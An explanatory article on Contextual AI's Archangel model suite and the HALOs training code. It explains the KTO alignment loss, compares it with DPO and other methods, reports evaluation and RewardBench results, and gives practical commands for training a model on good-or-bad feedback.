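# The Archangel models and the HALOs code: comparing and training language models with KTO

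## What was released and how the KTO loss works

Archangel is a suite of language models that researchers at the company Contextual AI and at Stanford University trained on human feedback so that others could compare methods of such training. The researchers took two families of open models, Pythia and Llama, at seven sizes from about 1 to 30 billion parameters, and applied each method using the same data. HALOs is the open code that produced the suite. The researchers released both with a new training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs that someone has marked as good or bad. The leading methods at the time needed pairs of outputs and a judgment of which one was better.

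### The people and the reason for the release

Kawin Ethayarajh, Winnie Xu, Niklas Muennighoff, Dan Jurafsky and Douwe Kiela wrote the paper on KTO. Ethayarajh was at Stanford and worked on it as an intern at Contextual AI. Jurafsky was also at Stanford, Xu and Muennighoff were at Contextual AI, and Kiela belonged to both. The work dates back to at least 2023, since Contextual AI, in its guide to the code, *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, asks users to cite a technical report from that year by the same authors except Muennighoff. The full paper, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), first appeared online on February 2, 2024, and was presented that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. Ethayarajh later held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton and is now Assistant Professor of Applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, according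 to Chicago Booth's *New Faculty Advance AI*.

The case for the release was mostly about data. Ethayarajh's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* gave two reasons why most organizations had been unable to train models on human feedback. The standard method had many components, and it needed people to compare outputs. A simpler method from Stanford, described below, had largely solved the first problem, but the second remained. Only a handful of public datasets held human preferences over text, and they were generic. A company that wants to know which of two outputs is the better assessment of the Italian economy has to pay a professional to compare them. Companies collect good-or-bad labels in the ordinary course of business, for example when they record whether a conversation with a customer ended in a sale.

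A sale is a crude measure of whether an answer was good. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the single label to be a weaker signal than a preference, but hoped the larger volume of data would make up for it.

### Fine-tuning, the reference model and DPO

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to reproduce example responses, such as good answers to instructions. A further stage uses human feedback, typically preference pairs, which each contain a prompt, an output that a person preferred and one that the person rejected.

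The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. A model trained only to raise the score may stop writing grammatical text, so the training objective also penalizes drifting from the starting model. That starting model, usually the product of SFT, stays frozen throughout and is called the reference model.

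Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, its loss is:

```
L_DPO = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)]
              − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )
```

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model drifts from the reference model. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

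The implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of an output and the reference model's. It starts at zero because the two models are initially identical. An implied reward of 5 means that the trained model is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the reference model to produce the output. The name comes from a result about RLHF: for the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective, beta times the implied reward equals the output's true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so this unknown term cancels when DPO subtracts one implied reward from the other. A loss for single outputs has no second output to subtract, so it needs another baseline, which KTO takes from behavioral economics.

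### The value function in prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a gamble pays 100 dollars with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a person might accept a sure 60 dollars instead, although the gamble is worth 80 dollars on average. Part of the theory's explanation is a value function, which turns an outcome z into the value that a person feels:

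```
v(z) =  (z − z0)^α         if z ≥ z0
v(z) = −λ·(z0 − z)^α       if z < z0
```

The reference point z0 is the outcome a person counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The exponent α produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ produces loss aversion. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to price monetary gambles, the median values were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, though individuals varied. With these values and a reference point of zero, a gain of 100 dollars has a value of about 57.5 and a gain of 200 dollars about 106, which is less than double. A loss of 100 dollars has a value of about −129.

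Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves it out, on the grounds that people never see the full range of what a language model might have written. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, later built distorted perceptions of probability into DPO, KTO and other losses.

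### From the value function to the loss

To adapt the value function from money to text, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the dollar amount with the implied reward, then changed the function in several ways.

The first change was to replace the power function with a logistic function. The power function's exponent makes training numerically unstable because the slope of the curve grows without limit as the outcome approaches the reference point. The logistic function has a similar shape, steep in the middle and flatter toward both ends, but avoids this problem. Unlike the power function, it also has a ceiling and a floor, which strongly affect which examples the model learns from.

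Beta multiplies the distance from the reference point inside the logistic function. A larger beta makes the curve flatten out sooner. In economic terms, a larger beta describes a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. In practice, beta limits how far the model moves from the reference model, much as it does in DPO.

KTO replaces the single λ of prospect theory with two weights, lambda_D for desirable outputs and lambda_U for undesirable ones. These weights follow the label, whereas λ in prospect theory applies to whatever falls below the reference point. A desirable output therefore carries lambda_D even while its implied reward is below the reference point. The two schemes coincide only once training has pushed all the desirable outputs above the reference point and all the undesirable ones below it, as the KTO paper acknowledges. Both weights are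 1 by default, so KTO with default settings has no loss aversion, the best-known feature of prospect theory.

DPO in effect uses the rejected output as its reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead assume that people judge an output against everything the model might have written, so they set KTO's reference point, z0, to the average implied reward of the model's own outputs. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference model, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. Computing it exactly would mean sampling from the model at every step, which is slow, so the code uses a rough estimate from each batch of training data.

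Put together, the loss is:

```
L_KTO = average over the data of [ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

r(x, y) = log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]
z0      = KL( π(y′|x) ‖ π_ref(y′|x) )

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ( β·(r(x, y) − z0) )    if y is desirable
v(x, y) = λ_U · σ( β·(z0 − r(x, y)) )    if y is undesirable
```

The symbol λ_y stands for the weight that applies to the example. It keeps the loss from going below zero and does not affect training.

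The reference point, z0, discourages the model from raising the probability of a desirable output through a blunt change that also raises the implied rewards of many other outputs. Such a change raises the KL divergence along with the implied reward, so the difference between them barely moves. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what is specific to the desirable output. This effect is only indirect, because training treats z0 as a fixed number at each step and does not try to lower it.

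Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time, using a derivative of the Mistral-7B model. Dropping the reference point lowered the score by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1. This is good evidence that the curve's flattening at the ends is important, but weaker evidence for the psychology, since a bounded curve might help for reasons unrelated to how people value text. The researchers themselves say that a value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly the wrong one for language. In a later lecture, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh still listed the right function for language, health or finance as an open problem.

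### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1, the reference point is 2 and both weights are 1. An output with an implied reward of 5 is 3 above the reference point, and multiplying that by beta gives 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574. If the output is desirable, its value is 0.574 and its loss is 1 minus that, or 0.426. If it is undesirable, the sign inside the logistic function flips, so its value is 0.426 and its loss is 0.574. Training raises the probability of a desirable output and lowers that of an undesirable one.

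The size of the nudge depends on the gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's parameters change. For one example it is:

```
gradient = ± λ_y · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇log π(y|x),   where z = r(x, y) − z0
```

The sign is negative for desirable outputs and positive for undesirable ones. Everything between the sign and the last term is a weight that sets how much the example counts in the update. The table gives the loss and the weight at four levels of implied reward.

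| Implied reward | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −48 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.0244 |
| 52 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.0007 |

At an implied reward of 52, the weight is about 37 times smaller than at 5. The implied reward is a sum over every token (word or piece of a word) in the output, so a 200-token answer reaches 52 with an average change of only 0.26 per token.

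### Why KTO ignores some examples

A desirable output at 52 is an easy example because the model is already far more likely to produce it than the reference model was, so there is little left to learn. A desirable output at −48 is a hard example because training has made it much less likely despite its good label. KTO gives both almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks to zero as its implied reward moves away from the reference point in either direction, provided that the last term in the formula stays bounded.

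Like KTO, DPO gives almost no weight to easy cases, but it still gives substantial weight to hard ones. With the same beta, a pair whose preferred output trails the rejected one by 50 has a weight of about 0.099, roughly 150 times what KTO gives an example 50 away from its reference point.

Whether this helps depends on why the example is hard. In the customer conversations, a clear and accurate answer may be labeled undesirable because the customer had no money that day. If the rest of the data trains the model to write clear and accurate answers, the implied reward of this one rises, its weight falls, and the bad label does little damage. Every implied reward starts at zero, so an example loses weight only after training on the others has moved its implied reward far from zero.

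But KTO can also stop learning from correctly labeled examples. If the right answer to a rare kind of question differs from the usual pattern, training on the common cases may lower that answer's probability until KTO stops learning from it. The model then underfits, learning the broad pattern but missing the exceptions. The KTO paper suggests a lower beta and more passes over the data. The calculated weights support lowering beta, since an example 50 away from the reference point keeps 94% of the maximum weight at a beta of 0.01, compared with under 3% at 0.1.

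*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the KTO paper, makes a related argument about annotators who disagree. Suppose 60% prefer output A and 40% prefer output B. With a beta of 0.1, the best solution under DPO still produces B more often than A if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B. KTO with equal weights pushes toward A. The conference version claimed that the best solution under KTO would always produce A. A later revision claims only that each update raises the likelihood of A relative to B, which leaves open how far training gets. It is also debatable whether DPO is at fault here, because its objective trades human preferences against staying close to the reference model, and a 60-40 split is not much reason to overturn a strong prior.

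Another of their theoretical results should be read with more caution. They show that two reward functions can imply the same preferences and the same best model but different amounts of human value, so fitting preferences need not maximize value. The proof adds a constant to every reward while keeping the reference point fixed. If the reference point is the average reward, as it is in KTO, the constant shifts it by the same amount and the difference in value disappears.

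### Human-aware losses

KTO belongs to a family that the authors named human-aware losses, or HALOs, from which the code takes its name. The label is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a machine, and the authors disclaim any suggestion that a simple formula is aware of human behavior. A loss f qualifies if it has this form:

```
f = average over the data of [ a · v( r(x, y) − E_Q[r(x, y′)] ) ] + C
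```

Here r is the implied reward, which a normalizing factor may rescale. E_Q is an average over a distribution Q of comparison outputs and supplies the reference point. The factor a is +1 or −1, C is a constant that depends only on the data, and v is a value function that never decreases. The loss must depend on how an output's implied reward compares with the reference point. For KTO, Q is the trained model itself and v is the logistic function.

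DPO fits the HALO definition if the rejected output counts as part of the prompt. The baseline is then the implied reward of that output, and v is the logarithm of the logistic function.

Showing that PPO-Clip, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, is a HALO takes more work. PPO-Clip compares the current model with the version from the previous step, one token at a time, and multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by an "advantage", a measure of how much better than expected the token was. It also clips the ratio to limit how much a single update can change the model. The previous version serves as the reference model, and the ratio is the exponential of the implied reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues construct a mixture of the two models for which the average implied reward is exactly zero, which gives a reference point of zero. The clipped ratio serves as the value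 function.

Two other methods in the comparison fail the test. Conditional SFT puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each training output, trains on all of them, and then asks for "good" outputs after training. Its loss depends only on the probability that the model being trained assigns to the output. Writing this loss as an implied reward minus a baseline would require the baseline to cancel the reference model's probability for each output. A baseline that is fixed for each prompt cannot do this unless the reference model assigns every output the same probability. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) pushes the probability of the preferred output above that of the rejected one by a set margin and adds an ordinary language modeling term. According to the KTO paper, it fails for the same reason.

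The definition has changed since publication. In the conference version, Ethayarajh and colleagues allowed any loss that is linear in the value term, let the baseline depend on other prompts, and required v to be concave for gains, so that each extra gain counts for less. They did not require v to be convex for losses, because a minority of people avoid risk with both gains and losses. The revision adopts the tighter formula above, with a baseline that depends only on the prompt. It is inconsistent about concavity, which the main text still requires for gains, while the proofs in the appendix assume only that v never decreases.

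PPO-Clip fits only the looser wording of the definition. Its value function follows an exponential curve, which gets steeper as the implied reward rises. This continues until clipping sets in if the advantage is positive, and across the whole range of gains if it is negative. In both cases the function breaks the concavity rule, which DPO and KTO satisfy. Dropping the rule keeps PPO-Clip in the family but weakens the link to prospect theory. The formal definition never required loss aversion, and without concavity it no longer requires diminishing sensitivity, so the reference point is the only feature Kahneman and Tversky described that remains.

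## Comparing alignment methods with the Archangel models

The definition of a human-aware loss doesn't establish whether such losses train better models. The Archangel models come from an experiment that Ethayarajh and colleagues ran to test this.

### What the suite contains

The suite starts from seven pretrained models. Four are Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The other three are Meta's Llama 7B, 13B and 30B, though the 30B model has 32.5 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the original Llama because Llama 2 has no 30B version.

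Every model was trained on the same mix of three public datasets. In Anthropic HH, people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains ranked replies to Reddit posts, and OpenAssistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

Sources differ on how many models are in the suite. Ethayarajh announced 56, from seven sizes and eight methods. Contextual AI's guide to the code lists ten methods at each size, which makes 70, and Contextual AI's collection page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, once showed 77 items. An eleventh method, SLiC after SFT, probably explains the higher number, since eleven methods at seven sizes would make 77. The guide omits this method, but Hugging Face hosts models trained with it, such as Contextual AI's *archangel_sft-slic_llama7b* and *archangel_sft-slic_pythia6-9b*. The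 announcement does not name its eight methods, so it is unclear which ones the count of 56 leaves out.

The eleven methods are SFT alone and five others, each with and without SFT first:

| Method | What it learns from | Label without SFT | Label after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Preferred outputs | sft | |
| Conditional SFT | Single outputs marked good or bad | csft | sft-csft |
| SLiC | Preference pairs | slic | sft-slic |
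| DPO | Preference pairs | dpo | sft-dpo |
| Offline PPO | Single outputs with a reward of +1 or −1 | ppo | sft-ppo |
| KTO | Single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable | kto | sft-kto |

### Choosing and prompting a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights. Each Archangel checkpoint has a name in three parts: the word "archangel", a label from the table and the base model. A hyphen stands in for the decimal point, so `archangel_sft-kto_pythia6-9b` is Pythia 6.9B after SFT and then KTO. The models load with Hugging Face's Transformers library:

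```
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "ContextualAI/archangel_sft-kto_llama7b"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
```

The weights take two bytes per parameter, or about 13.5 gigabytes for a Llama-7B model and 65 for a Llama-30B one.

A comparison is cleanest when the two models' names differ in only one part. Comparing `sft-kto` with `sft-dpo` on the same base model isolates the effect of the loss, and comparing `kto` with `sft-kto` shows what SFT contributes. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B are nearly the same size but had different pretraining, so comparing them helps show how much the quality of the pretrained model matters, which is one of the questions in Ethayarajh's announcement.

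All the models expect prompts in the format of Tulu V2, a family of open chat models. According to Contextual AI's model card for the Llama-7B KTO model, each turn begins with `<|user|>` or `<|assistant|>` on its own line, followed by the text of the turn on the next line. The first turn must be the user's, and the prompt must end with `<|assistant|>` and a line break, after which the model writes its reply. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, adds a beginning-of-sequence token automatically, so adding one by hand results in two. The prompt doesn't need an end-of-sequence token.

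The tokenizers of the conditional SFT models have additional tokens for the "good" and "bad" markers. The prompt should also have one of these markers at the very end, because a test without it is unfair to the method.

Contextual AI tagged both Pythia and Llama models, including *archangel_sft-csft_llama7b*, with the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. But *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), which compares alignment methods on the same two model families, lists only Pythia under Apache 2.0 and puts Llama 7B and 13B under Meta's Llama licence. Meta released the original Llama weights for non-commercial research, and another company's tag does not lift that restriction. The Pythia models are therefore the safer choice for commercial work.

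### How the methods compared

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave the models prompts from the test portions of the datasets. They then asked GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, whether each answer was better than the SFT target, judging by helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The SFT target is the preferred response in the dataset, which SFT would have used as its example. A win rate of 50% means that a model's answers are about as good as the targets. Matching the targets is hard for small models because people wrote many of them.

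At every model size, the human-aware losses (DPO and offline PPO) matched or beat the losses that are not human-aware (conditional SFT and SLiC). After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant only for models with 13B or more parameters. Only the Llama 13B and 30B models trained with human-aware losses reached a 50% win rate.

For models up to 7B, none of these methods added much to SFT alone. This may be partly because the SFT examples were the preferred outputs from the same datasets, so SFT had already taught the models much of what the later stage could teach. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect larger gains where the data for the two stages differ more, or where the base model is stronger.

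More surprisingly, offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, even though it had no learned reward model and used only +1 for preferred outputs and −1 for rejected ones. The researchers took this as a sign that a good-or-bad label might be enough. Offline PPO was still unstable and sensitive to its settings, and KTO was their attempt at a loss that would use such labels more reliably.

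The suite's version of PPO differs considerably from the PPO that companies use for RLHF, because it trains only on fixed data and never updates the older model that it compares the new one with. To compensate, the researchers let the ratio between the two models' probabilities range from 0.25 to 4, instead of the typical 0.8 to 1.2. The suite therefore has no model trained with full RLHF to compare with its DPO and KTO models.

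When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, the differences were larger, and KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B. At 13B and 30B, KTO alone was also competitive with SFT followed by KTO. No other method in the comparison, used alone, was competitive with its own SFT-first version.

KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on Pythia. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity before the choice between them matters. If capacity means size, this cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-12B is larger than Llama-7B. The quality of pretraining seems a more likely cause. *Unified Preference Optimization* left Pythia-12B out of its tests because the model had performed poorly with a wide range of methods in the KTO paper.

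Without SFT, DPO made answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length about the same. Since conciseness was one of the criteria, DPO's extra length itself probably reduced its number of wins. Some of KTO's lead without SFT may therefore come from DPO models failing to stop, rather than from worse advice or more errors at the start of their answers.

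The paper includes one set of Llama-30B responses to a user who wants shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The model trained with SFT alone praised the show but recommended nothing. The KTO model named three series, and the offline PPO model named one. The DPO model put asterisks where the titles should have been, then generated several more user questions and answered them. It had gone through SFT before DPO, so SFT does not always prevent a model from writing the user's turns, though this is a single example that the researchers picked.

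### Learning rates, old models and the choice of baselines

The researchers trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, which sets how large a step the model takes at each update. They later found that the learning rate affects results more than any other setting, and that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5e-6 for KTO, compared with DPO's default of 5e-7. The Archangel KTO models are therefore probably weaker than they could have been, which makes their results against DPO more impressive.

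The same decision weakens the case for human-aware losses as a family, because settings that suit DPO may not suit conditional SFT or SLiC. The researchers also simplified SLiC by using the SFT data for its language modeling term, because sampling from the reference model, as the original version does, was slow. The comparison includes only two losses from each family, and they differ in many ways besides whether they meet the definition of human-aware. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether being human-aware is what helps.

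The error bars on the KTO and DPO win rates are 90% binomial intervals. They account for the limited number of test prompts, but not for how much the results might change if someone trained the same model again.

The base models, Pythia and Llama, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models, so a gap between two methods on Llama-7B may not carry over to a model people would use today. Their age has one advantage, which *Unified Preference Optimization* gives as a reason for choosing them. Developers of newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma had already cleaned the data and tuned the models for safety, which makes it harder to tell what a further alignment method adds. Archangel is better suited to studying the methods than to choosing a model for a product.

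The version of the code also matters to anyone adding a new method to the comparison. *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a later edition of the guide, describes a substantial revision since the release. The Archangel models were trained with an earlier version, and the original code is still available in a separate "legacy" branch.

### Checking the judge against people

A language model judged all these comparisons, so the researchers also ran a smaller test with people. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, which is not part of Archangel, with DPO and another with KTO. Both versions answered 256 random multi-turn prompts from the OpenAssistant test set. Workers at an outside annotation company chose between each answer and the SFT target. They skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

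| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% |

Human judges and GPT-4 ranked KTO and DPO in the same order, but the gap was about half as large with GPT-4. The difference was significant only with human judges.

GPT-4 agreed only moderately with humans on individual answers, matching 68.7% of their judgments for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. If they had judged independently, with the win rates in the table, they would have agreed about 57% of the time for KTO and 52% for DPO, so the actual agreement was 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. That makes GPT-4 useful for averages over hundreds of prompts, but not for deciding which of two particular answers is better.

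The test supports KTO's lead over DPO, but only for one base model and one dataset. It does not directly check any of the Pythia or Llama win rates, and it leaves out conditional SFT, SLiC and offline PPO.

### Archangel models as reward models

Individual checkpoints have had few downloads. Hugging Face at one point counted 15 in a month for Contextual AI's *archangel_kto_pythia6-9b* and 17 for *archangel_sft_llama30b*. But *RewardBench*, a benchmark by an outside group (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 Archangel models as reward models, which the original paper had not done.

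A model trained with DPO or KTO can do this job because its implied reward is itself a score. Each test item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The model gets the item right if the better answer has the higher implied reward, so guessing scores 50%. The items cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning, along with older preference datasets that count for half as much. The overall scores were:

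| Base model | SFT+KTO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.0 | 51.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54.4 | 51.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama 7B | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama 13B | 57.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama 30B | 58.9 | 57.3 |

KTO scored higher at all seven sizes, although the lead is negligible for Pythia-12B and Llama-7B. The benchmark checks scores against known better answers, so these results do not depend on GPT-4 to judge the models' writing. However, they measure how well a model ranks answers, and a model that writes good answers can still be poor at ranking those written by others.

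None of the 14 Archangel models is a good reward model. The best model on the benchmark scored 89.0. On the harder chat questions, which include polished answers to a slightly different question, all 14 did worse than guessing.

DPO beat KTO on safety for all three Llama models, scoring 50.9 to KTO's 39.1 at 13B. The safety score tests whether a reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests without favoring refusals of harmless ones. KTO still led overall at 13B, mainly because it scored higher than DPO on chat (84.1 to 71.2) and reasoning (70.8 to 44.0).

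On the older preference datasets, the 14 models scored between 53.0 and 58.6, even though these datasets include test data from Anthropic HH and SHP, two of the three sources that the models trained on. Lambert and colleagues note that annotators disagree so often on such data that accuracy reaches at most 60 to 70%, so the best Archangel models are fairly close to the limit.

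## Training a model with the HALOs code

The code that produced Archangel can also train other models on other feedback. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers its staff marked as good and 10,000 they marked as bad. It wants to train Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, on a machine with eight GPUs.

### The original code and the revision

The original code, on the legacy branch, is based on the code for DPO. It has separate scripts for training, sampling and judging, and runs on one machine only. Contextual AI trained every Archangel model on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs. The revised code starts all training through one script, `launch.py`, and can spread a job over several machines. Reproducing Archangel requires the original code. The rest of this section describes the revised code, which is the better choice for new projects.

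*Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* concedes that the library does less than TRL. In exchange, the code is small enough to modify by hand, and its parts are separate:

- A dataloader turns the data into batches.
- A trainer computes the loss.
- Hydra, a configuration library, combines settings from files with those on the command line.
- Accelerate, a Hugging Face library, starts a process on each GPU.
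- Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) splits the model and its training state among the GPUs, so that none has to hold everything.

### Preparing the data

The company can put its examples in a JSON file with the same fields as the sample file for binary feedback. Or it can write a short function called, say, `get_support`, that returns the training or test data, and then use the name `support` in any command. KTO's dataloader, `UnpairedPreferenceDataLoader`, also accepts preference pairs. It labels the preferred output in each pair desirable and the rejected one undesirable, so n pairs become 2n examples.

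Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive. A preference only ranks two outputs, so the better of two bad answers is still labeled desirable. Rankings of three or more answers cause another problem. If annotators rank A above B and B above C, splitting the ranking into its three pairs gives A two desirable labels, C two undesirable labels, and B one of each. With equal weights and the same reference point, B's two updates cancel out.

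KTO may also benefit from seeing both answers to the same prompt when its data comes from converted pairs. To test this, the researchers used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but the 90% intervals, about 3.6 points either way, are too wide to show that it beats DPO with so much less data.

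When feedback comes as ratings, the researchers suggest choosing a threshold between good and bad and giving more weight to extreme scores. KTO is less promising when the data contains only good examples. In a test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO on desirable outputs alone averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same data.

### Weighting good and bad examples

With ten bad examples for every good one, the bad ones would dominate training. The researchers advise choosing the weights so that

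```
1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5
```

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With lambda_U at 1, the company's ratio is lambda_D × 1,000 / 10,000, so lambda_D should be between 10 and 15.

The researchers tested a similar imbalance on Llama-7B by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples and keeping all the undesirable ones. With 90% discarded, they set lambda_D to 13.33, which makes the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples 4 to 3. The model still outperformed its DPO counterpart.

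The range is only a starting point. A 4-to-3 ratio worked best on the Archangel datasets, but 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers that GPT-4 rated. The researchers suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

The company has no pairs, so KTO is the natural choice. For paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO if the preferences are fairly clean and consistent, because KTO may underfit. They recommend KTO if the data is noisy or contradictory.

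Part of their case is the theorem about annotators who disagree over two outputs, A and B. Let p be the share who prefer A, with p above one half. DPO's loss is lowest when

```
π(A)/π(B) = [p/(1−p)]^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)
```

With a 60-40 split and a beta of 0.1, the first factor is about 58, the threshold given earlier. With both weights equal to λ, the KTO loss is

```
L = λ + λ·(2p − 1)·[ σ(u_B) − σ(u_A) ],   where u = β·(r − z0)
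```

This falls as A's implied reward rises and as B's falls. The ICML proof that the optimal KTO model always produces A relied only on this and did not account for z0 also depending on the model. The revised proof holds z0 fixed, as training does at each step, so it shows only that each update favors A.

The strength of the update is proportional to 2p − 1, so a 60-40 split produces an update one-fifth as strong as unanimous agreement would. The update also weakens as the implied rewards move away from the reference point, so training may end with B still ahead.

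The advice is also hard to apply, since a developer rarely knows how noisy a dataset is. The researchers attribute KTO's good results on public datasets to noise in the data, but they did not test this by varying the noise. Training a small model with each loss is a better way to choose one.

### Running SFT and KTO

The company first has to decide whether to run SFT. The researchers published recommended settings for Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba, along with the scores those settings produced after training on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the trained model's answers over a GPT-4 model's, and the scores here are corrected for length.

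| Model and method | Beta | AlpacaEval | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, SFT then KTO | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO only | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SFT then KTO | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, KTO only | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |

For Llama-3 8B, skipping SFT lowers scores only slightly, except on math. For Qwen, skipping SFT raises the AlpacaEval score but lowers the BIG-Bench Hard score by 12 points. Beta also differs between the rows, so SFT may not fully explain these differences.

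If the company chooses SFT, it could use UltraFeedback, which the code calls `ultrabin`:

```
accelerate launch --config_file accelerate_config/fsdp_8gpu.yaml launch.py \
  model=llama loss=sft exp_name=support_sft datasets=[ultrabin] \
  ++model.name_or_path=meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B ++cache_dir=/data/models
```

The second command starts from the result and runs KTO on the company's own file:

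```
accelerate launch --config_file accelerate_config/fsdp_8gpu.yaml launch.py \
  model=llama loss=kto exp_name=support_kto datasets=[data/support.json] \
  ++model.name_or_path=meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B ++cache_dir=/data/models \
  ++model.load_from=/data/models/support_sft/FINAL/ \
  ++lr=5e-6 ++loss.beta=0.05 ++loss.desirable_weight=12
```

The values of `model` and `loss` are names of configuration files, and the double plus signs add or override individual settings. The finished model is saved in `/data/models/support_kto/FINAL`. Before the first run, the user should log in to Weights & Biases, the service that records training statistics. Otherwise one process waits for the login and the others eventually fail with a socket timeout, which is hard to trace to the missing login.

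Two options in the revised code save memory. `++model.use_peft=true` turns on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The code merges the added weights into the model at the end, but intermediate checkpoints contain only the added weights. `++cache_reference_logprobs=true` computes the reference model's probabilities once and stores them, which works because the reference model never changes. Later jobs with the same reference model can reuse the stored file.

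### How the code estimates the reference point

To avoid generating new outputs at every step, the code estimates z0 from outputs already in the microbatch, the group of examples that a GPU processes at once. It pairs each prompt with the next example's output, and the last prompt with the first output. It then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of −3, 1, 4 and 2, the estimate is 1.

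KTO needs a microbatch of at least two examples because it estimates the KL term by pairing each prompt with another prompt's output. It doesn't use matched outputs for this estimate because people often chose them as especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large implied rewards.

Replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upward. Training can also bias it downward, because a model that learns to avoid bad outputs may avoid them after any prompt. The researchers argue that people's judgments are biased too, because people compare an output with others they happen to have seen recently. This is only an analogy and doesn't show that the two biases match.

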